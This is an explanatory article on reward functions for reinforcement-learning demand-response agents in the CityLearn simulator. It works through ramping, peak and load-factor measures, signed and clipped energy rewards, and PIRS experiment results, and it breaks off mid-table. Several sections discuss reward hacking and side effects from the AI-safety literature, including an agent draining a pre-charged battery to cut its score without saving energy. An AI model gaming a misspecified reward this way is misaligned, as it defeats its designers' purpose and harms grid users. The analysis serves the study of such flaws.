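# Reward design for demand-response agents: how energy-only objectives affect grid ramping and peak load

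## What does a demand-response agent do, and how is strain on the grid measured?

Demand response means shifting or cutting electricity use to suit the needs of the power system. A utility might pay households for permission to turn down their air conditioners on a hot afternoon, or charge less for electricity at noon, when solar output is high, than at seven in the evening. US regulators count both as demand response. Under their definition, customers depart from their normal pattern of use either because the price changes over time or because someone pays them to use less when wholesale prices are high or the supply is in danger. Demand response in the seven US wholesale markets came to 33,272 megawatts (MW) in 2024, according to FERC's *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025), a staff report from the federal energy regulator. That could cover about 6.5% of peak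 demand in those markets.

A demand-response agent is a controller that decides when the devices in a building draw power. It spares households from following electricity prices hour by hour, which few want to do. The simplest agents are rule-based controllers, which follow a few if-then rules or a fixed schedule, such as charging a battery every night from ten until six. Others are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to raise a numerical score, the reward. A designer has to write the formula for that score, called the reward function, and low energy use is an obvious thing to include. But grid operators care about when buildings draw electricity as well as how much. A neighbourhood with a modest annual total can still draw its electricity in short, high peaks, and a reward that depends only on the total gives the agent no reason to avoid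 them.

Researchers have studied these agents mostly in simulation. A group at the University of Texas at Austin reviewed the literature in 2019 and found that only a small fraction of the articles had tested a learned controller on physical equipment.

### The devices

A battery gives an agent the most freedom. It can charge from the grid or from rooftop solar panels, and later supply the building or export to the grid. But some energy is lost as heat during charging and discharging, so a battery with an efficiency of 90% over a full cycle returns 9 kilowatt-hours (kWh) for every 10 it takes in. Each cycle also slightly reduces the battery's capacity. *CityLearn v2* (Nweye, Kaspar and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator for groups of buildings. Its battery model includes the energy loss, the capacity loss and the slower charging of a battery that is nearly full.

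A hot-water tank stores heat instead of electricity. The agent can heat the water hours before anyone needs it, but the tank can release that heat only as fast as the household uses hot water. In one simulated house that Nweye and colleagues discuss, nobody used hot water in 330 of 407 hourly steps, and the tank rarely released all the heat it could hold.

A heat pump moves heat into or out of a building, and an agent can vary its power, for instance to warm the rooms before electricity prices rise in the evening. Heat pumps are less efficient at heating when it is colder outdoors, so moving heating from a mild afternoon to a freezing night uses more electricity for the same warmth. *CityLearn* (Vázquez-Canteli, Dey and colleagues, 2020), which describes an earlier version of the simulator, gives the heat delivered per unit of electricity as η × T / (T − T_out), where T is the temperature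 of the heated water, T_out is the outdoor temperature (both in kelvin) and η is a technical efficiency, typically between 0.2 and 0.3. With water at 50 °C and η at 0.25, a heat pump delivers about 1.8 units of heat per unit of electricity at 5 °C outdoors and 1.3 at −10 °C.

The agent may also control an electric car charger. The car's battery is available only while the car is plugged in, which depends on the owner's schedule, and it must hold enough charge when the owner leaves. Some chargers also let the car feed electricity back to the building or the grid.

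### Learning from a reward

At each time step in training, the agent receives an observation, which is a list of numbers such as the hour, the outdoor temperature, the electricity price and the battery's charge level. It responds with an action, which is one number per device. For a battery, the number might range from −1 to 1, where negative values are the share of its capacity to discharge and positive values the share to charge. For a heat pump, it might range from 0 to 1, the share of full power to use. The simulator then calculates the effect on the building and returns the next observation and a reward.

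An agent's policy maps its observations to actions. Training changes the policy to raise the total reward over an episode, which is one run of the simulation from start to finish. *PIRS* (Zaregarizi and Yavari, 2026), an experiment on reward functions for buildings, uses a calendar year of 8,760 hourly steps as one episode and trains for 50,000 steps, or about 5.7 simulated years. Later rewards count for less. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99 per hour, a reward a day away keeps 79% of its weight and a reward a week away keeps only 18%, so an agent has good reason to prepare for tomorrow evening but little reason to prepare for next month.

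Many experiments in this field use Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions. One neural network, the actor, picks the actions, and others, the critics, estimate how much reward will follow. SAC maximises the expected discounted sum of r_t + αH, where r_t is the reward at step t, H is the entropy (randomness) of the policy and α is its weight. The entropy term rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied.

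During training, the designer's aims influence the agent only through the reward. The agent may observe the electricity price, but if the reward does not depend on that price, the agent gains nothing by avoiding expensive hours as such.

### The CityLearn simulator

Much of the evidence on reward functions comes from CityLearn, an open-source simulator. Vázquez-Canteli and colleagues built it because research teams were testing their controllers on different buildings with different measures, so their results couldn't be compared. The equipment it can simulate includes batteries, heat pumps, hot- and chilled-water tanks, solar panels and electric cars, according to LF Energy's *CityLearn*, the project's current home page.

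CityLearn simulates a district, which is a group of buildings, and records their combined load, usually every hour. The example district in the 2020 paper has nine buildings: an office, a fast-food restaurant, two retail buildings and five apartment blocks. To calculate each building's net electricity consumption for an hour, CityLearn adds the electricity used for heating, cooling, hot water and appliances to what the battery and car charger take in, then subtracts what they give out and the solar output. The district's net consumption is the sum over all its buildings.

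In the early version, heating and cooling demand was fixed in advance. The agent could only control when energy was stored and released, and a backup controller overrode any action that would have left a building short of heat, cooling or hot water. The agent therefore could not reduce energy use by making occupants uncomfortable. In version 2, an agent can also turn down a heat pump, and a neural network predicts the resulting indoor temperature.

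Researchers can have one central agent control the whole district, with all the observations and a single reward, or give each building its own agent and reward. Agents in separate buildings can also share information. The choice matters for peaks because they arise in the buildings' combined load. A central agent can observe every building's battery and meter, whereas an independent agent may be unable to detect that its neighbours have all started charging too.

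CityLearn does not model the grid, so high demand never overheats a cable or exceeds what power stations can supply. Except during simulated power cuts, a building can draw unlimited electricity. The simulator measures strain on the grid only through statistics computed from the load, and this strain affects what an agent learns only if the reward includes it. Nweye and colleagues recommend CityLearn for quick comparisons between controllers, prefer more detailed tools for absolute energy and cost figures, and say that it still needs validation in real districts.

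### Why steep ramps and high peaks are costly

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment. *Electricity Markets* (2014), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that power systems run the plants with the lowest operating costs first and add costlier ones as demand rises. The last plants to start are called "peakers". The economist Akshaya Jha writes that peakers cost the most per megawatt-hour but can change their output very quickly, while traditional baseload plants produce power cheaply but take a long time to start and reach full power.

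Peakers stand idle most of the year, but they still have to be built, staffed and maintained for the few hours when demand is highest. GAO's *Electricity*, a later report on these plants, found 999 of them in the United States in 2021, most gas-fired. GAO puts their combined capacity at 237,367 MW and their output for the year at about 129 million megawatt-hours, which works out at roughly 6% of what they could have generated by running all the time.

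Ramps are expensive for a different reason, and a system can face a steep one on a day without an unusual peak. When the sun sets over a region with many solar panels, their output disappears just as people come home and use more electricity, and other plants have to fill the gap within a few hours. CAISO, the grid operator for most of California, tracks this using the load that remains after subtracting wind and solar output. The largest three-hour rise in 2025 was 24,896 MW, in March, or an average of 138 MW per minute, according to CAISO's *Final 2027 Flexible Capacity Needs Assessment and Final 2027 Availability Assessment Hours* (2026). CAISO forecasts a rise of 29,228 MW for March 2027.

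Plants have to be ready before such a climb begins. According to GridLab, until a market reform in May 2026, California's grid operator committed many local gas plants a day ahead and had them running at their minimum level earlier in the day so that they could ramp up in the evening. Nweye and colleagues note that in extreme cases, when plants cannot raise their output fast enough, operators resort to rotating blackouts.

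Engineers size cables, substations and transformers for the highest load they must carry, so a higher peak requires more equipment or overloads what is already there, even if it lasts only an hour. LF Energy counts the cost of peaks across generation, transmission and distribution, and mentions that flexible demand can let a utility put off upgrades to its local feeders. Unmanaged car charging, by contrast, could raise peak electricity demand by up to 20%, according to an estimate cited by Nweye and colleagues.

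Storage can remove much of the strain if it charges and discharges at the right hours. In a talk on the California grid, Rothleder (2026) projected that the largest three-hour ramp in 2040 would be about 68,000 MW without batteries and about 24,000 MW with them.

### Measuring the load

Researchers judge an agent by a handful of numbers computed from net electricity consumption. Write E_t for the net consumption in hour t, which is negative when a building exports more than it draws. Signed consumption keeps the negative values, so exports offset imports. Clipped consumption replaces them with zero, which in symbols is max(E_t, 0). For a load that runs from hour 1 to hour n, the main measures are:

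- total consumption = E_1 + E_2 + … + E_n
- ramping = |E_2 − E_1| + |E_3 − E_2| + … + |E_n − E_(n−1)|
- daily peak = the largest E_t in a day, averaged over all the days of the test
- load factor = average E_t ÷ largest E_t, so that a perfectly flat load scores 1

This example follows one house with solar panels and no battery over six hours. The panels produce more than the household uses for the first two hours, and then the sun goes down. Each step lasts an hour, so a load of 1 kilowatt (kW) uses 1 kWh per step.

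| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed net load (kW) | −2 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Change from the hour before | | 0 | +3 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Clipped net load (kW) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Change from the hour before | | 0 | +1 | +2 | −2 | 0 |

Clipping the signed load raises the house's total from 2 kWh to 6 kWh and lowers its ramping from 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 kW to 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 kW. The peak stays at 3 kW. The average load rises from a third of a kilowatt to 1 kW, so the load factor rises from one ninth to one third.

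Both conventions are valid, but they measure different things. The clipped total of 6 kWh is the energy the household buys from the grid. For ramping, the signed version is closer to what a grid operator has to manage, because the house goes from supplying 2 kW to taking 1 kW between the second and third hours, and other plants must supply the full 3 kW difference. Clipped consumption shows a ramp of only 1 kW. Vázquez-Canteli and colleagues defined their load measures on clipped consumption, while Nweye and colleagues use signed consumption for ramping, peaks and load factor.

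A district's net load also depends on whether the houses' loads are added before or after negative values are clipped to zero. If one house exports 2 kW while its neighbour draws 2 kW, the district's net load is zero, but clipping each house's load before adding gives 2 kW. Ramps can cancel in the same way. If one house's load rises from 1 to 3 kW while another's falls from 3 to 1 kW, each house has a ramp of 2 kW and the district has none.

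Ramping also has a weakness that isn't obvious from its name. It adds up all the movement in the load, regardless of how fast any single climb is. The house's rise from −2 to 3 kW in two hours adds 5 kW to its ramping, and the same rise over one hour or five would add just as much. A high score can come from one long evening climb or from a battery that repeatedly switches on and off all day. The Californian figure measures the largest change within three hours, so it does identify steep climbs, and the two measures don't always rise and fall together.

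The calculation can vary even between measures with the same name. The documentation for CityLearn, a simulator from the Intelligent Environments Lab in Texas, gives the ramping formula with absolute changes, but the code's default setting adds up only the rises. This makes the signed ramping of the house 5 kW instead of 7, which matches the clipped figure above only by coincidence. The discrepancy matters less over a long test, because total rises and total falls can differ only by the gap between the first and last values of the load. Over a year, the rises therefore come to almost exactly half of all the movement, and the factor of two cancels out when researchers compare two controllers by the same method.

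The load factor depends on the period over which the average and maximum are calculated. Nweye and colleagues calculate it day by day, while the default in the code is a window of 730 hours, about a month. If a load stays at 1 kW for 30 days except for a single hour at 3 kW, the daily load factors average 0.98, because only one day is affected. Calculated over the whole month, the load factor is 0.33. An agent that causes one such peak a month therefore scores well under the daily method but poorly under the monthly one.

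### Ratios to a baseline

Researchers usually report each measure as a ratio rather than in kilowatts. They divide it by the value that a baseline controller reaches on the same buildings in the same weather, and the result is here called a KPI ratio (for key performance indicator). They replace the load factor with 1 minus the load factor, so that lower is better for every measure. For the house above, this is two thirds on clipped consumption. In the first CityLearn competition, for example, a score of 0.88 meant that an agent did 12% better than a rule-based controller.

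Ratios make a small district comparable with a large one, but their values depend on whether consumption is signed or clipped. Suppose an agent makes the house draw one extra kilowatt-hour in the last hour. The clipped total rises from 6 to 7 kWh, a ratio of 1.17, while the signed total rises from 2 to 3 kWh, a ratio of 1.5. In a district that exports nearly as much as it imports, the signed baseline is close to zero, so the ratio can become very large.

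The choice of baseline matters most. Zaregarizi and Yavari divide by the results of a rule-based controller that operates the equipment. Another common baseline, which CityLearn also provides, is the same district with its storage idle. If an agent produces ramping of 900 kW over a test, a rule-based controller 600 kW, and the district with idle batteries 1,000 kW, the agent scores 1.5 against the controller and appears to have made the load far more erratic, but it scores 0.9 against the idle batteries and appears to have smoothed the load. Two agents from one study can still be compared because they share a baseline. A score of 1.5 means 25% more ramping than a score of 1.2, whatever the baseline was. Scores from different studies can't be compared directly if their baselines differ, because a 1.5 in one paper and a 0.9 in another could describe the same load.

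## What does a reward for low energy use leave out?

An energy-only reward depends solely on total net electricity consumption. Training adds up the hourly rewards, so the order of the hours doesn't affect the total. A building that draws 1, 3, 1 and 3 kWh in four successive hours uses 8 kWh, and so does one that draws 1, 1, 3 and 3, or one that draws 2 every hour. An agent would get the same score for all three loads, even though their ramping is 6, 2 and 0 kW.

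### One house, four schedules

The example house shows how much freedom this leaves. Without a battery, its net load over the six hours is −2, −2, 1, 3, 1 and 1 kW, a total of 2 kWh. We then add a battery that holds 4 kWh and can charge or discharge at up to 2.5 kW. The battery starts and ends the six hours empty, and we assume for now that it loses no energy.

The agent can store the whole solar surplus in the first two hours and use it after sunset, in hours three to six. If the battery releases 0.5, 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5 kWh in those hours, the house draws a steady 0.5 kW from the grid. If it releases 1 kWh in each of them instead, the house needs the grid only in the fourth hour, when it draws 2 kW. The agent could also charge and discharge at full power in alternate hours, discharging in the second hour, when the house is already exporting, and charging in the third, just after sunset.

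| Schedule, no losses | Net load by hour (kW) | Signed total (kWh) | Clipped total (kWh) | Ramping (kW) | Peak (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery idle | −2, −2, 1, 3, 1, 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Solar stored, even release | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Solar stored, uneven release | 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Alternating | 0.5, −4.5, 3.5, 0.5, 3.5, −1.5 | 2 | 8 | 24 | 3.5 |

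The signed total is 2 kWh in every row, and no other schedule could change it. Write L_t for the load without the battery and B_t for what the battery takes in, which is negative when it discharges. The net load is E_t = L_t + B_t, so

E_1 + … + E_6 = (L_1 + … + L_6) + (B_1 + … + B_6) = 2 + 0.

The second bracket is zero because a lossless battery that starts and ends empty gives back exactly the energy it took in. The agent therefore has nothing to learn here from a signed energy-only reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which studies when it is safe to train an agent on an imperfect reward, calls such a reward "trivial".

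The alternating schedule raises ramping from 7 to 24 kW. When ramping is calculated from clipped consumption, which ignores exports, it rises from 5 to 13.5 kW.

### What losses change

Real batteries lose energy, and the signed reward measures that loss. Suppose the battery returns 90% of what it takes in. Each alternation then draws 2.5 kWh and gives back 2.25 kWh, so three of them waste 0.75 kWh and raise the signed total from 2 to 2.75 kWh. When the battery stores the solar surplus, it takes in 4 kWh and returns 3.6 kWh, so it wastes 0.4 kWh and the signed total is 2.4 kWh.

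| Schedule, 90% efficiency | Net load by hour (kW) | Signed total (kWh) | Clipped total (kWh) | Ramping (kW) | Peak (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery idle | −2, −2, 1, 3, 1, 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Solar stored, even release | 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Solar stored, uneven release | 0, 0, 0, 2.4, 0, 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Alternating | 0.5, −4.25, 3.5, 0.75, 3.5, −1.25 | 2.75 | 8.25 | 22.75 | 3.5 |

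The signed total is 2 kWh plus a tenth of the energy that the battery takes in. This total is lowest when the battery takes in nothing, so the best policy under the signed reward is to leave the battery idle. An agent that learned this policy perfectly would not harm the grid, but the household would get no benefit from its battery.

The reward penalizes the agent by 0.1 kWh for each kilowatt-hour that passes through the battery, whether that energy flattens the evening peak or adds to it. Alternating scores worse than storing solar power only because more energy goes through the battery. The penalty is also small relative to the damage, because consumption rises by 0.75 kWh while ramping more than triples.

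A reward for low energy use barely accounts for battery wear. Alternating between charging and discharging puts the battery through almost two full cycles in six hours. In an example from Vázquez-Canteli and colleagues, a battery loses 0.001% of its original capacity per cycle. At that rate, alternating around the clock for a year would use up about 2.7% of the capacity, compared with less than 0.4% for one full cycle a day. The reward would reflect this loss only later and indirectly, when the battery can store slightly less energy.

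### Signed and clipped rewards

The CityLearn simulator's default reward is clipped so that exports score zero. The documentation page *Reward Function* gives the formula as min(−e, 0), where e is a building's net consumption. An hour in which the building imports 3 kWh scores −3, and an hour in which it exports 2 kWh scores 0.

The clipped total equals the signed total plus all exports, so the agent can improve its score by exporting less. In the house with a 90% efficient battery, each kilowatt-hour of stored surplus saves 0.9 kWh of evening purchases, and storing the whole surplus cuts the clipped total from 6 to 2.4 kWh. The clipped reward therefore encourages the agent to store solar power, even though the signed reward would be highest if it never used the battery.

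A designer who intends to use the clipped reward could easily end up with the signed one. The same documentation page has a template for a custom reward that adds up the buildings' emissions and negates the total without clipping it. Replacing emissions with net consumption in that template would produce the signed version. CityLearn's code reference also describes a reward that goes further than clipping, with a "solar penalty" for exporting while the agent's storage still has room.

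The right version depends partly on what exports are worth. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026), a thesis by an entrant in the 2022 CityLearn competition, clips electricity cost at zero because the competition's pricing scheme paid nothing for surplus power. A participant, ludwigbald, objected in *Should There be Negative Counterfactual Carbon Emissions?*, a thread on a CityLearn competition forum, that the simulator in effect burned excess solar power. The participant argued that an agent should get credit for exporting it because it displaces dirtier generation. An organiser agreed that this was a simplification and said that an accurate credit would require modelling which power stations run when.

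Clipping also distorts the measure of energy use when there are several buildings. CityLearn clips each building's consumption separately and, for a central agent, adds up the results. Suppose a house has a surplus of 2 kWh at noon and needs 2 kWh in the evening, while its neighbour needs 2 kWh at noon. If the house's battery stays idle, the neighbour uses the surplus and the pair buys 2 kWh from the grid. The reward counts 4 kWh, because clipping sets the house's export to zero. If the house stores its surplus instead, the neighbour buys 2 kWh at noon and the house buys 0.2 kWh in the evening to cover battery losses. The pair buys 2.2 kWh, and the reward counts the same amount. Storing the surplus therefore improves the agent's score by 1.8 but raises the district's energy use by 10%.

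Calling a reward "energy-only" therefore leaves much of it unspecified. Zaregarizi and Yavari write that the energy term in their experiment rewards lower normalised net electricity consumption, but they don't state whether exports count. If exports count and the batteries lose energy, the ideal agent would hardly use them, whereas if exports don't count, it would charge them from solar power.

### Many equally good schedules

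Many schedules earn the same top score under the clipped reward. Without losses, the lowest clipped total for the house is 2 kWh, and every schedule that avoids exports reaches it. Ramping among these schedules ranges from 0.5 to 4 kW and the peak from 0.5 to 2 kW. Losses narrow the choice because charging from the grid then wastes energy, but they don't determine when the battery should release its solar power. The even and uneven releases in the second table both total 2.4 kWh, although one has eight times the ramping of the other.

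In this house, even the worst of the tied schedules puts less strain on the grid than an idle battery, but that depends on how the load varies over the day. Suppose another house has a surplus of 2 kW for one hour, then a load of 1 kW for six hours. With an idle battery, its ramping is 3 kW, all from the change at sunset. A lossless battery that stores the surplus can fully cover two of the six hours. If it covers the second and fourth hours after sunset, the hourly load in kW is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. Ramping rises to 5 kW, even though the clipped reward is at its maximum.

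When the reward scores schedules equally, parts of the training method unrelated to the grid can still lead the agent to prefer one. One is the discount factor. At 0.99 per hour, the value in Zaregarizi and Yavari's experiment, a kilowatt-hour is penalised 1% less if the house draws it an hour later. For the six-hour house without losses, the agent would empty the battery as early as it could, giving loads of 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 kW. That schedule happens to be fairly smooth, but its discounted total is only about 1% better than that of the schedule with the 2 kW spike, so an agent could easily miss the difference. Soft Actor-Critic's entropy bonus can also affect the choice, because it favours switching at random among actions that earn the same reward.

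### Side effect or reward hacking?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two ways a misspecified objective can go wrong, negative side effects and reward hacking. A side effect arises when the objective covers one task and omits the rest of the environment, implicitly treating the rest as unimportant. For example, a robot rewarded for moving a box knocks over a vase in its path. In reward hacking, the agent finds an easy solution that maximises the formula but defeats its purpose, such as a cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing any mess. The textbook chapter *Social Impact* gives similar examples of a delivery robot, which may spill coffee on the carpet if told to be as quick as possible and may throw mail away if told to leave none undelivered.

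Steep ramps from an energy-only agent count as a side effect rather than reward hacking, because the house uses as much energy as the reward records. It would be reward hacking if the battery began the test full and the agent emptied it without having to refill it. This could cut the signed total by almost 4 kWh without saving the household any energy.

Amodei and colleagues add that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, or harm to other people's interests. This applies well to the electricity grid, where a household pays almost nothing for its own ramps and everyone connected to the system shares the expense of peaking plants and thicker cables.

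An energy-only agent can therefore do exactly what its owner wants and still cause the problem. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) note in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that side effects can occur even when the agent's objective matches its user's goals. They classify side effects by properties such as severity, reversibility and whether the agent can avoid them while completing its task. In the six-hour house, avoidability depends on the reward. The agent can choose the smoothest schedule without losing reward under the clipped reward, but under the signed reward with losses, switching from the idle battery to the even release lowers its reward by 0.4 kWh.

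*AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses "reward hacking" more broadly, for any effective but unintended way of obtaining reward, including behaviour that is valid under the scoring rules but inconsistent with the underlying goal. An agent that picks the alternating schedule in the lossless house might qualify under that definition, though with a signed reward it would gain nothing by doing so. *AI Finds A Way* also separates flawed rewards, which need a new reward, from loosely constrained environments, which need a change to the environment. The missing ramping term is a flaw in the reward. A designer could fix the drained battery by changing the environment so that the agent must recharge the battery to its starting level.

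Skalse and colleagues formally define two reward functions as hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They call the simpler reward a simplification if it only turns some differences into ties, without reversing any ranking. The clipped reward looks at first like a simplification of what a grid operator wants, because it scores the even and uneven releases equally, while the operator would prefer the even one.

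The ties become reversals, however, once the agent can act at random. Suppose one agent always chooses the uneven release, while another chooses the even release on a random 90% of days and leaves the battery idle on the rest. With losses, the first averages a clipped total of 2.4 kWh and ramping of 4.8 kW, and the second averages 2.76 kWh and 1.24 kW. The clipped reward ranks the first agent higher, but an operator who gave substantial weight to ramps would choose the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all randomised policies, two non-trivial rewards can avoid such reversals only if they rank every policy identically.

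Almost every practical reward fails the test, but Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. A later definition counts fewer rewards as hackable. According to *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a definition of reward hacking should apply only to rewards that were reasonable stand-ins to begin with, and should state how low the true reward must fall. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the second condition as J(π*) < J(π_ref), where J is the true return, π* is the best policy under the imperfect reward, and π_ref is a reference policy. The imperfect reward must also correlate with the true one under the reference policy.

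Whether the signed reward appears to do harm depends on the reference, much as KPI ratios depend on the baseline. The best policy under this reward leaves the battery idle. This makes nothing worse for a house whose battery was already idle, but compared with a rule-based controller that stores solar power and releases it evenly, it raises ramping from 0.6 to 7 kW, an increase a grid operator could reasonably object to.

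### A missing term and a wrong weight

A reward can also include ramping but give it too little weight. Suppose the signed reward subtracts 1 for each kilowatt-hour of consumption and λ for each kilowatt of ramping. With the 90% efficient battery, the total penalty is 2 + 7λ for leaving the battery idle and 2.4 + 0.6λ for storing solar power and releasing it evenly. At λ = 0.01 the penalties are 2.07 and 2.41, so the agent leaves the battery idle, as it would with no ramping term. At λ = 0.1 they are 2.70 and 2.46, so the agent stores the solar power. Under the clipped reward, by contrast, any positive weight separates two schedules that were tied.

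In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed rewards they wrote for simulations of road traffic, a COVID outbreak, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They compared three types of flaw. A misweighted reward contains the right considerations in the wrong proportions. A reward with an ontological error captures a goal through the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A reward with the wrong scope measures the right thing over too small an area or period. CityLearn's building-by-building clipping is close to an error of scope, because it counts energy at each house's meter when the quantity of interest is the whole district's energy use.

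In the COVID simulation, the agent tightened or relaxed social distancing rules, and the true reward combined health, economic and political costs. Giving health too little weight in the agent's reward didn't lower the true reward. But when the agent's reward left out political cost, larger agents imposed restrictions before the public could see many infections, and the true reward fell. Pan and colleagues classify this omission as an ontological error, although it is the closest of their nine cases to an energy-only reward that omits ramps.

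That comparison suggests that leaving a term out is worse than underweighting it, but one pair of rewards can't establish a rule. In the traffic simulation, underweighting lane changes lowered the true reward. Across all nine cases, the flaws lowered the true reward in five.

The cleaning robot in Skalse and colleagues' paper illustrates when an omission is safe. It has three rooms to clean, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot's reward covers two of the rooms, the reward never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. If it covers only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the reverse. The paper's rule of thumb is that a reward can omit details as long as all the omitted details together matter less than any single detail it includes. An energy-only reward falls far short of this condition. It ranks schedules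 by differences of a tenth of a kilowatt-hour, and no grid operator would accept 15 kW of extra ramping to save that much.

### When must an omission do harm?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, optimising any incomplete objective for long enough makes its designer worse off by an arbitrarily large amount. If the proof covered demand-response agents, an energy-only reward would eventually damage the grid.

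In their model, the designer cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the robot's reward depends on only some of them. The attributes compete for a limited resource, expressed as a constraint C(s) ≤ 0 on the state s, where C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The robot keeps increasing its reward until it gets as close to the maximum as the constraint allows.

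The first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lower bound. If a missing attribute were still above its lower bound, the robot could reduce it a little, use the freed resource to increase a rewarded attribute, and get a higher reward, so the process would not have settled.

The second theorem gives conditions under which the robot's optimisation is certain to take the designer's utility below any given level. For any level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. The lower bound of an attribute missing from the reward must also be low enough. One sufficient condition resembles diminishing returns, in that as an attribute grows, the benefit of a further unit relative to its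 use of the resource has to shrink towards zero. In the paper's illustration, a content recommender has four goals and a reward that covers two of them. Whichever two the reward covered, total utility eventually fell below its starting point.

In the house example, the two attributes are energy savings and a smooth load, and the reward includes only energy savings. The theorems apply only if giving up smoothness always allows more savings. Under the clipped reward, this is not true of the best schedules. An agent that has stored all the solar power and releases it evenly can't get its total below 2.4 kWh by making the load rougher.

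Under the signed reward with losses, an agent can save energy by making the load rougher, but only up to a point. Leaving the battery idle instead of releasing its energy evenly saves 0.4 kWh but raises ramping from 0.6 to 7 kW, and a well-trained agent would make that change. Alternating makes the load much rougher still, but it uses 0.75 kWh more than leaving the battery idle. The first theorem would predict the roughest possible load, but the agent would leave the battery idle, so the house would have the same load as it did without a battery.

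The battery also physically limits how much ramping the agent can cause. Its output can change by at most 5 kW from one hour to the next, the swing between full discharge and full charge. Over five hourly changes, that adds at most 25 kW to the house's own 7 kW of ramping, so the total can't exceed 32 kW whatever the agent does. That much ramping would be bad for one house, and worse for a street if every battery did it at once.

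For this battery, the energy-only reward is either unaffected by ramps or slightly penalizes the battery use that causes them. Some other devices would give the agent a reason to create ramps. A heating system can save energy by letting rooms cool overnight and reheating them quickly in the morning, so creating that steep climb in demand would raise the reward. Amodei and colleagues warn that an agent may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" in its task, and here the energy saving provides an advantage.

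Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. An agent that earns reward by creating ramps should follow that pattern with further training. A battery agent with a signed reward should instead earn more of both, because each improvement in its score means less energy passing through the battery. If it still produces a jagged load, it has not yet learned its objective well.

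## What happened when only the reward was changed?

The schedules for the example house show what an energy-only reward permits, but not which schedule a trained agent would choose. In May 2026, Zaregarizi and Yavari published PIRS ("physics-informed reward shaping"), an experiment in which they trained agents on four rewards, one of them energy-only, and kept the rest of the training the same. The energy-only agents produced 2.4 times the ramping of a rule-based controller and a daily peak almost 50% higher. Agents whose reward included a physical model of human comfort did much better. Zaregarizi and Yavari attribute the improvement to the physics, but the experiment's design makes that explanation hard to accept.

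The simulated homes come from the first phase of the 2022 CityLearn competition. *The CityLearn Challenge 2022* (Nweye, Nagy and colleagues, 2023) describes them as five of 17 houses in a neighbourhood in Fontana, California, designed to generate about as much energy in a year as it uses. The electricity-use data come from the houses' smart meters, and the simulation gives each house a battery.

One central Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) agent controls all five homes. Zaregarizi and Yavari trained it for 50,000 steps (5.7 simulated years) with the default settings of a standard software library. They used five random seeds for each reward, for a total of 20 runs. All agents had the same network size, learning rate and training time, so differences between the groups should come from the reward.

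### The four rewards

Each reward is a weighted sum of three terms:

r = w_energy × r_energy + w_comfort × r_comfort + w_grid × r_grid

The energy term rewards low net electricity consumption. The grid term penalises consumption in proportion to the current electricity price, or to carbon intensity if the data include no prices. Only the comfort term's definition differs between rewards.

| Reward | Energy weight | Comfort weight | Grid weight | Comfort term |
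|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Penalty for leaving a band around the thermostat setting |
| Energy-only | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Naive comfort | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Distance from 21 °C |
| PIRS | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Predicted Mean Vote |

Predicted Mean Vote (PMV), an index from the ISO 7730 standard, estimates how a group of people would rate a room's temperature on a scale from −3 (cold) to 3 (hot), where 0 is neutral. It uses a model of how the body gains and loses heat, with six inputs: air temperature, radiant temperature, air speed, humidity, physical activity and clothing. Zaregarizi and Yavari fix the air speed and activity level and assume lighter clothes from June to September. Their comfort term is 1 − |PMV|/3, which is 1 for a neutral room and 0 at either end of the scale.

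The naive comfort term is max(0, 1 − |T − 21|/5), where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius. It equals 1 at 21 °C and falls to zero at 16 °C and 26 °C.

Zaregarizi and Yavari gave the manual and PIRS rewards identical weights so that a comparison between them would isolate the definition of comfort.

### The results

Each result is the ratio of a KPI to its value under CityLearn's built-in rule-based controller, and lower is better. Figures are means over five seeds, plus or minus one standard deviation.

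| Reward | Cost | Carbon | Electricity use | Ramping | Daily peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1.112 ± 0.013 | 1.092 ± 0.014 | 1.032 ± 0.014 | 1.548 ± 0.063 | 0.963 ± 0.031 |
| Energy-only | 1.350 ± 0.031 | 1.262 ± 0.022 | 1.204 ± 0.017 | 2.361 ± 0.133 | 1.455 ± 0.127 |
| Naive comfort | 1.403 ± 0.058 | 1.301 ± 0.061 | 1.242 ± 0.064 | 2.466 ± 0.177 | 1.494 ± 0.068 |
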